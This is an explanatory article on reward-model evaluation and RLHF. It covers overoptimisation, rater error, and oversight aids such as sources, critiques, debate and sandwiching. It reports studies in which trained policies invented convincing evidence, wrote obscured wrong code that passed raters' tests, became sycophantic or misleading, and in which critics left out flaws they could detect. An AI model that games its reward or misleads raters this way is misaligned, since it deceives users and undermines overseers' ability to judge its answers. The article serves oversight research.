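*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* presents Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with two parts. The first measures how well a reward model agrees with 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. In the second, a language model writes 32 answers to each question from five existing benchmarks, and an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. The reward model then has to pick the right answer from pairs of one right and one wrong answer by the same language model.

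The two answers are similar in style without any rewriting, and the errors are ones that a model made naturally. A baseline that rewards longer answers scored 48% on both general knowledge and graduate-level science, compared with 50% for guessing, so length didn't help identify the correct answer in those subjects. The reward models scored between 54% and 77% on general knowledge, but only between 53% and 59% on graduate-level science. These results are from 2024.

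*RM-Bench* (2024) comes closer to the procedure described above. It used GPT-4o to answer factual questions and then to insert errors into those answers, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Human annotators checked that each original answer was correct and each altered one was wrong. Only the 183 questions that passed both checks were kept, so the test may be missing some of the best-hidden errors because annotators could not confirm them.

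In *RewardBench 2*, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark has separate sections for factual errors and for off-topic or unresponsive answers, which roughly match hidden errors and clearly wrong answers. These are some of the scores published in June 2025:

| | Factual errors | Off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 87.2% | 96.8% |
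| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | 74.1% | 90.3% |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest overall score of the models tested. It failed on only 1.6% of the off-topic items but 15.4% of the factual ones.

The factual scores may be partly wrong because two language models decided which answers were accurate. An answer entered the test only if both models agreed, and the researchers spot-checked the labels. An answer with an error that both models missed would count as correct. Some of the false answers also came from models instructed to make subtle mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes models make when answering normally.

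Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports results on RewardBench 2, Preference Proxy Evaluations and JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers and emphasises factual and logical correctness. But none of the benchmarks can isolate the effect of lay ratings on a reward model, because the models they compare differ in size, design and training data. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical reward models, one on lay ratings and one on expert ratings, and run the same test on both.

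### When the reward model judges better than its raters

The position paper *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) states that reward models and automatic metrics "already outperform non-expert raters" in many cases, and that only the best annotations can improve them further. It cites three studies for this but gives no figures of its own. The claim is plausible because a reward model averages out the independent mistakes of many raters and can draw on knowledge from the language model it started from.

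Where it holds, agreement with lay raters is the wrong standard. Suppose raters pick the true answer in 70% of pairs and a reward model does so in 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The reward model agrees with the lay raters on 66% of pairs. A less accurate model that copied all the raters' choices would agree with them on 100% of pairs and be right on 70%. A developer who selected reward models by their agreement with lay raters would therefore choose the less accurate model.

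An experiment by Gehrmann shows how hard such results can be to interpret. He had language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether an article supported a summary of it, and compared their verdicts with human ones. The models matched the human verdicts 70% to 74% of the time. The human raters had agreed with one another only 73% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries. We can't tell from the human labels whether the two models judged more accurately than the raters or made the same mistakes as each other.

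An expert does not have to check every pair to test whether the reward model prefers wrong answers that sound right. In the calculation above, the reward model and the raters disagree on 34 of every 100 pairs, and the reward model is right on 27 of those. Checking only the disagreements would miss the 3 pairs on which both are wrong. That figure assumes they make mistakes independently, but a reward model trained on ratings from people with the same beliefs as the raters will share more of their mistakes. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the pairs on which they agree.

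## Training a model against the reward model

A developer can train the policy to write high-scoring answers instead of filtering extra answers to every question. But if the reward model scores a false answer slightly higher than a true one, training can make the policy usually give the false answer.

### The objective and its solution

Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

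The first term is the average score of the answers y that the policy writes to question x. The second is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to π₀, the policy before training. KL is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a low β lets the policy change more to get a higher score. Some papers, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), write the penalty with 1/β instead, so that a high β means a weak penalty.

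In practice, the training algorithm usually subtracts the penalty from the score of each answer, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe:

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

An answer that the policy now writes twice as often as before loses 0.69β points. If one answer has a higher penalised score than another, the policy gains by writing it more often, which in turn raises the penalty on it. The gains run out when all answers have the same penalised score. Solving for π at that point gives

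π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times exp(r/β), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this. Wolf and colleagues, for example, set β to 0.0001 and stopped after 6,000 training steps. With a penalty that small, the number of steps probably limits the policy more than the penalty does.

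### How a slight preference grows

In the filtering example, half of the policy's answers about simvastatin and clarithromycin are clearly wrong, 30% contain a hidden error and 20% are correct. If the correct "No" scores 0, the remark about winter infections scores −2.94, because 95% of raters prefer the "No" to it. The false "Yes" scores +0.41, because 60% of raters prefer it to the "No".

With β = 1, clearly wrong answers have a weight of 0.5 × 0.053 = 0.026, answers with hidden errors have 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, and correct answers have 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. These add up to 0.676, which is Z. Dividing each weight by Z gives about 4% clearly wrong answers, 67% answers with hidden errors and 30% correct answers.

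| β | Clearly wrong | Hidden error | Correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | −1.35 |
| 5 | 34.6% | 40.5% | 24.9% | −0.85 |
| 2 | 16.8% | 53.9% | 29.3% | −0.28 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 66.5% | 29.6% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 77.0% | 22.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.40 |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes clearly wrong answers, and it peaks at about 30% when β is around 1.3. By then few clearly wrong answers are left, and further training mostly replaces correct answers with false ones. The average score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watches only the score would choose the last row.

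The 0.41-point difference matters so much because training multiplies the odds of the false "Yes" over the correct "No" by exp(0.41/β). Before training, the policy writes three false answers for every two correct ones. With β = 0.1, it writes about 86 for every correct one. If the raters had split evenly, both answers would have the same score and accuracy would approach 40%, the same limit as for the filter. If 60% of them had preferred the correct "No", accuracy at β = 0.1 would be 97%. At this β, training therefore makes the policy almost always give the answer that a modest majority of raters preferred, whether or not it is correct.

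Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. If p is the share of answers that have some fault before training, then training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the fault, and m₀ is the average among the rest. At β = 1, the share of answers with hidden errors rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 0.323) / 0.676, or 36.5 percentage points, from 30% to 66.5%.

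The factor p(1 − p) is small for a policy that rarely makes the mistake, which gives capable models some limited protection. Suppose a policy gives the false "Yes" once in 1,000 answers and the correct "No" otherwise. After training, it would give the false answer about 1.5 times in 1,000 with β = 1, and about 55 times in 1,000 with β = 0.1.

The averages also depend on exp(r/β) rather than on r itself, so a few very high-scoring answers can dominate them when β is low. If a few false answers score exceptionally well, strong training can make correct answers less common even though they score higher on average. The paper mainly applies this to sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward model's bias towards answers that agree with the user predicted whether optimisation would make a policy agree more often with users' false beliefs.

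### Overoptimisation

In the table, once training goes beyond β ≈ 1.3, the trained reward keeps rising but the true reward falls. This is overoptimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure overoptimization carefully. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the labels, optimised policies against those models by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and then scored the results with the gold model.

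The gold score rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL between the new policy and the old one, these formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

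Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the fall in the gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more. Like stopping early, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

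Gao and colleagues discuss several causes. One is random error in the reward model. If an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. Under these assumptions, noise shrinks the gain but cannot turn it into a loss. They mainly attribute the fall in true quality to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, for example, the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

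In the simvastatin example, the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, so neither cause applies. Accuracy falls because the ratings themselves are faulty. Gao and colleagues call this a separate source of overoptimisation and say that leaving it out is the main limitation of their study. They measured the gap between the trained reward and the human reward, and their gold model could not be wrong because it set the standard for correctness.

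Later measurements have the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's verdicts were used as the measure of true quality. Correcting for length did not solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

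Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the number of ratings matters. They derived a rule for the largest gain a developer can achieve:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much larger than log M, the extra divergence brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. To test how the gain depends on M, reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The highest gold score followed √log M closely, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

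If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. The trend also held with noisy labels, when a third of them differed from the gold model's ranking. But this noise was random and centred on the right order, unlike errors from a false belief that raters share. Aouad and colleagues also used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

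### When human raters judge the trained policy

To see whether training widens the gap between what is true and what people accept, researchers have to show people a policy's answers from before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this for the two tasks described earlier, in which the policy answered questions about long stories or wrote programs.

For the stories, the researchers started from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it separately against two reward models. One was task-specific, trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such stories, and the other was general, trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests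 of their own.

The raters were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with Python experience. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with access to the story, and ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more money for correct judgements. Each rater gave their confidence that the answer was right, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Nobody told them whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

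| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, so the extra approval did not reflect better answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Each story question had only two options, so the policy chose the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument for that answer changed.

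The raters' comments suggest how the arguments improved. The policy made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments stuck to one side. For a question about academic journals, the trained policy invented economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

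Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and they often passed every test that a rater wrote. In one case, the untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the rater's first one. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but all of the rater's tests. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

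In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report repeating the training with the true reward, which the policy earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed all the tests. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the stories, the policy had no incentive to explain itself well, and raters often found its explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. The false positive rate rose far less than under the original rewards. A developer who compared the policies by their gain in approval would therefore choose those that had become more persuasive over those that had become more accurate.

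### The failed replication and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, whose rerun with the full stories is described earlier, had planned to build on this work. When they ran the original code on the stories, the trained policy chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers. Looking for the cause, they found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question.

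A policy in that position can do little more than guess. It can still raise its score by arguing better, and the reward model never received the story, so it could not recognise invented evidence. The critics regard both features as bugs that push a policy towards misleading people, and complain that the paper does not mention them. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it leaves the story out of the policy's inputs too, so a reader could easily take the omission for an abbreviation.

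Their rerun covered only the general reward model. Besides supplying the full story, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time the training reward rose together with accuracy, which reached 72%.

The critics then withheld the story from the reward model again and truncated it for the policy, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the full story caused most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they define as the true reward falling while the trained reward rises, no longer occurred. That part of the original result therefore depends on the choice of model or on the instructions. They did not test which, citing a limited computing budget.

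The definition of reward hacking also excludes a policy whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments grow more persuasive, even though the original raters faced such a policy. The critics showed no answers to people, so we cannot know from their rerun whether the false positive rate would still have risen.

The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward model were intentional. They withheld the story from it to simulate people who lack the time to check every answer against a long article. They also said they had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception. They defended shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts long texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

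The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model, because raters who know no pharmacology are in much the same position as a reward model that has not seen the story. The reply is much less convincing about the policy. A company may well cut its training texts, but an experiment in which the policy cannot know the answer gives little evidence about a policy that can.

For raters who cannot check an answer, the relevant case is a policy that has the facts, trained against a reward model that lacks them. A current language model has probably learned that clarithromycin interacts with simvastatin, but most of its lay raters don't know this. Neither side tested such a case on the stories. In the original experiment, both models lacked most of the evidence, and in the successful rerun both had all of it. The rerun shows that the original result is not an inevitable effect of training on human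 preferences, and that a policy can become more accurate when the reward model has the evidence.

The programming task is closer to the relevant case. Its reward depended on two simple tests. The critics point out that about a third of the problems were cut short before the policy saw them, and that a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have favoured dense, hard-to-read code. But they did not rerun this task, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The task therefore gives better evidence that training can exploit what raters fail to check, although that evidence comes from one small model and ten students.

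The critics do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence by comparing a model before and after such training. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the highest satisfaction rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, its answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

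### Recognising trouble during training

A developer can save copies of the policy at intervals during training and measure each copy's reward model score, its approval from lay raters, and its accuracy as judged by experts. Because training is designed to raise the score, a higher score is little evidence of improvement unless the other two measures rise with it.

| Score | Lay approval | Expert-checked accuracy | Likely cause | Response |
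|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat or down | Flat or down | The policy exploits errors in the reward model | Collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model |
| Up | Up | Flat or down | The policy exploits errors that raters make | Stop, and return to an earlier copy |
| Up | Flat or down | Up | Answers are more accurate but less persuasive | Continue, and don't select by approval |

Without the expert's check, the first and last cases look the same, although they call for opposite responses.

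Other signs are easier to find. Counting how often the policy gave each answer would have exposed the policy that chose the same letter 98% of the time. A developer can also use the false positive measure of Wen and colleagues, which takes questions that both copies of the policy get wrong and compares how often raters accept each copy's answer. If the rate rises, the errors are becoming harder for raters to see.

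Examining a model's internal activations may not help yet. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes those activations as input. It worked well on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on programs from the policy trained against the two simple tests.

### Fresh ratings

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote, so it becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Developers often respond by collecting ratings of the new policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b · d · log k to the final gold score.

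Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds, again with a reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new reward model on the ratings from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest ratings. Starting each round from the original policy was robust, whereas policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

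Fresh ratings from the same kind of rater don't correct a mistake those raters share. In the simvastatin example, 60% of lay raters would prefer the false "Yes" in every round. Further rounds can even lower accuracy if each one starts from the last policy and measures the KL penalty from there. Two such rounds at β = 1 multiply the original probabilities by exp(r) twice, which is the same as one round at β = 0.5. Accuracy is 29.6% after the first round, 22.8% after the second, and about 1% after the tenth. If each round starts from the original policy and measures the penalty from it, accuracy stays at 29.6%.

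### Expert spot checks and early stopping

Whoever does the spot checks needs more knowledge or time than the raters had. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who read a few answers themselves can be misled in the same way as the raters. The checker should judge answers to the same questions at each stage, without knowing which version of the policy wrote them.

If an expert checks 100 answers and finds 30% correct, the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 points in each direction, so the developer could easily miss a fall from 29.6% to 22.8%. With 400 answers from each copy, such a fall would barely be detectable. Checking mainly questions where lay raters are likely to be wrong makes better use of the expert's time, as long as the developer does not treat the result as the policy's overall accuracy.

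Early stopping means keeping the copy from before accuracy began to fall. In the example, this is the policy at β ≈ 1.3, which gives 30% correct answers. But by then the share of hidden errors has doubled to 61%, because plausible false answers have replaced most of the clearly wrong ones. If a false answer does more than about a third as much harm as a correct one does good, patients are better off with the untrained policy. Harm is therefore a better basis than accuracy alone for deciding when to stop, and using it usually means stopping sooner.

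A developer can also change what the policy trains on. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that keeps sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement with the user. A similar penalty for hidden errors would require a way to detect them, which lay raters cannot provide. They can, however, tick "cannot judge". If that leaves the "Yes" and the "No" with equal scores, training at β = 1 gives 38% correct answers instead of 30%, and lowering β moves this towards 40% instead of zero. Hidden errors still rise from 30% to 57%, because training makes clearly wrong answers rarer and the reward model does not score correct answers above hidden errors.

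## Giving raters evidence, critiques and debates

Lay raters accept the false "Yes" about simvastatin because they see nothing that shows why it is wrong. A developer can give them a source, a critique written by a language model, or a debate between two models. They then have to decide whether a passage supports a claim, whether an alleged mistake is real, or which model's argument is sound. This is often easier than knowing whether two medicines interact, but whoever chooses the source or writes the argument can also use it to mislead the raters.

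### Sources chosen by the policy

OpenAI tried showing raters sources in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages, which the browser stored with the page's title and domain name. When the model had finished browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer from the question and the stored quotes. Without these references, raters would have had to research each claim themselves, which the researchers considered too difficult and subjective.

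The 56 contractors were generally well educated, and five of them supplied about half of the data. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well each claim was supported, and then said which answer was more useful overall. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. For most of the project, however, raters only had to give the overall verdict in nine comparisons out of ten.

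Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of them. The reward model received the references along with the question and answer, so it had the same evidence as the raters. For training, they used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equal. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the more detailed ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

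The best system used best-of-64 sampling. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers hired new contractors and removed the references, so that result doesn't show whether people can use references to check facts.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures, whereas GopherCite was less truthful than the model it was built from. Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's results to Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable pages, and one answer claimed that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". The researchers did not directly test how many subtler errors remained,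 because their raters found such errors hard to spot.

In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI warned that references would eventually not be enough, because a sufficiently capable model would choose sources that people find convincing even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Training encourages this, since a rater who sees only the chosen passages cannot mark an answer down for what the model left out. OpenAI already saw signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. Citations also make an answer look more authoritative.

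### Sources chosen independently

The policy cannot choose misleading sources if someone else selects them. In *WikiHowQA*, Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues (2023) tested this with answers to how-to questions from WikiHow. The evidence came from web pages that each WikiHow article's author had cited, and a program picked the most relevant passages for each sentence.

The researchers took 95 answers and planted errors in four out of five, with an average of 4.5 errors per answer. For example, they changed "5 minutes" to "15 minutes", or told the reader not to turn a vehicle off before opening the hood. Thirty-four crowdworkers highlighted anything they found misleading. One group saw only the question and answer, while another could click on a sentence to see passages about it, with the relevant words highlighted.

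Raters who were given passages found 35% of the planted errors, compared with 21% for raters without them. Passages helped most with changed numbers and reversed instructions, where detection more than doubled. They helped people who knew the topic as well as people who did not. The passages did not seem to make raters too suspicious, since those who had them marked only two sound answers as misleading, compared with four in the other group.

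Raters with passages still missed 65% of the errors. But by the score-gap formula, even this improvement could change which answer a reward model prefers. Suppose that every rater who notices an error picks the true answer, and that the others pick it only 30% of the time because they share a false belief. If q is the share who notice, the true answer gets a share of

p = q + 0.3 · (1 − q)

When q rises from 21% to 35%, the true answer's share of the choices rises from 44.7% to 54.5%, and its score goes from 0.21 points below the false answer's to 0.18 points above it.

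An answer with a single error, like the "Yes" about simvastatin, is harder to catch than one with several. If raters noticed errors independently, they would miss all four errors in an answer 39% of the time without passages and 18% of the time with them. They would miss a single error 79% of the time without passages and 65% of the time with them.

Bolotova and colleagues then had people compare human-written answers with those of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that had also received relevant passages. Raters could consult passages for both answers. They preferred the model's answer for 56 of 100 questions and the human's for 15, and called the rest ties. The researchers read the model's answers themselves and found that many were incoherent or contained factual mistakes. Some passages lacked the fact needed to expose a mistake, and fluent writing misled raters even when the instructions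 in an answer were impossible to follow. The researchers could not record how often raters opened the passages.

### Critiques

A critique points to a particular fault in an answer. A critique of the false "Yes" might be that clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin in the blood. Few lay raters would think of that, but they can look for clarithromycin on the NHS page about simvastatin. Checking an alleged mistake is usually easier than finding one, provided the rater has something to check it against.

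In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write such critiques. They worked mainly with summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting was a video game.

Raters who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who did not. When people wrote summaries to be misleading, critiques helped raters find the intended flaws 50% more often. Most of the flaws that assisted raters reported came directly from the model's critiques. These raters probably found fewer flaws by themselves than unassisted raters did, perhaps because the model had already listed the obvious ones.

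All these raters had the original text, so they could check each objection. The critiques pointed them to faults they could have found with more time. A critique based on pharmacology doesn't help a lay rater in the same way unless it comes with a source. Without one, the rater has to decide whether to trust the critic. A false objection to the correct "No", such as "patients must never interrupt a course of statins", would sound just as expert as the true objection to the "Yes".

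A model may also fail to mention a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models to judge whether an answer contained any flaw. They found no clear trend that critiques caught up with these yes-or-no judgements as models grew, which suggests that even large models leave relevant knowledge out of their critiques. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, although their own answers were harder to criticise.

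*LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer programs. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), critiques helped people find flaws in code written by models, but critics can also invent problems.

Elasky and colleagues provide recent figures on both kinds of mistake by critics. In their experiments, a language model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with another model's answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. Across five pairs of models, the critic wrongly endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers and objected to between 1% and 16% of the correct ones. (These percentages are calculated from the shares of all answers that the paper reports.)

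How far a rater should trust an objection also depends on how often the policy is wrong. Qwen3.5-122B, a large open model, objected to 73% of wrong answers and 4.7% of correct ones. About 26% of the answers it judged were wrong, so 85% of its objections were justified. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and the critic behaved in the same way, the justified share would be

(0.05 × 0.73) / (0.05 × 0.73 + 0.95 × 0.047) = 0.45

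A rater who accepted every objection would then reject more correct answers than wrong ones. Critics therefore have to raise fewer false alarms as policies improve, or raters have to check each objection themselves.

### Debate and consultancy

In the classic form of debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. If the judge does better after a debate than after a consultancy, the opposing argument has helped. Consultancy resembles what raters normally do, which is read a chatbot's answer and its explanation.

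Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Elasky and colleagues note that debate tended to beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debaters can then supply evidence by quoting the parts that matter. The advantage shrank when the judge had the text too. In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues reported that neither one-turn nor two-turn debate helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

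Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge label answers more accurately when it can see the answers in full. All the debaters and judges were language models, and the debaters were always stronger than the judge. A proposer wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic then chose whether to agree or disagree, and both gave two rounds of speeches. The judge read the problem, the answer and the speeches and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic.

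Three pairs of models worked on 976 programming problems, which the researchers checked with hidden tests. Two pairs worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the model has to infer a rule from examples and produce a grid of coloured squares. The main measure was *macro-F1*, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally. For each class,

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

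and macro-F1 is the average of the two values. A judge that approves everything gets a low score, even if most of the answers are correct.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 to 15.7 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs and made no significant difference for the other two (+1.4 and −0.2 points).

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the false positive rate was 49% after consultancy and 22% after a debate. Of the 120 answers, 75 were correct and 45 were wrong. The judge accepted 22 of the wrong answers after consultancy and 10 after a debate. It also accepted 74 of the correct answers after consultancy and all 75 after a debate. If the developer rewarded every accepted answer, 77% of the rewards would go to correct answers with consultancy and 88% with debate.

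The same calculation for all five pairs gives these approximate false positive rates. "One critique" means the judge saw the answer and the critic's first statement but no further speeches.

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate | One critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 36% | 49% | 22% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 40% | 70% | 47% | 49% |
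| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 64% | 61% | 33% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 40% | 42% | 42% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 32% | 38% | 43% | 32% |

On the puzzles, judges accepted more wrong answers after hearing only the proposer's defence (consultancy) than with no arguments, so comparing debate with consultancy overstates the benefit of debate. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 40% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 47% after a debate. Debate still improved its labels overall, because it rejected only one of the 72 correct answers after a debate, compared with 25 when it saw no arguments.

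For the three pairs that improved, a single critique worked about as well as a full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict with either one in 94% to 99% of cases. A critique also costs less and takes less time to read. On the programming problems, adding a second proposer with its own answer and defence made no significant difference for one pair of Qwen models and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the other.

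### When the judge does not check

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. The three pairs that improved met both conditions, and the other two did not. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' reasoning. When gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict without a critic, it had checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%. In one case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table that wrongly showed the program had a special rule for zero, then approved the program with 99% confidence. No person checked Claude Opus's assessments, so the exact rates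 are uncertain, but the drop is large.

By contrast, one Qwen judge approved a faulty program after trying it mostly on the examples in the problem. When a critic objected that the program's lower limit was wrong, the judge worked out a new test case and found the error.

The gains from debate also depended on the judge and its instructions. For the larger Qwen pair, the benefit over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with simpler instructions, and to 3.3 with a stronger judge model. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The judge's accuracy after a debate hardly changed, but its accuracy without one rose.

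In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate raised the judge's false positive rate from 30% with the answer alone to 90%. The researchers blame errors in the tasks and their tests. For example, one task said that a date range included both its first and last day, but its test expected one day fewer, so a judge who approved a program that followed the instructions was marked wrong. A later review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The explanation is plausible, and it shows that errors in an answer key can make an aid look harmful.

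Elasky and colleagues did not train any policy on the labels, so the effect of debate on training remains unknown in this setting. A policy trained against a judge could learn to write arguments that the critic doesn't challenge, and this can't be observed in an experiment with fixed models. It is also unclear from the experiment whether people would benefit as much as the model judges did.

### Sandwiching

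Researchers can test whether an aid works for people by running a *sandwiching* experiment. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a non-expert tries to supervise a model that is capable of the task, and an expert who takes no part in the supervision judges the result. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the expert's. If unaided non-experts judge 60% of answers correctly, aided non-experts 70% and experts 90%, the aid has closed a third of the gap.

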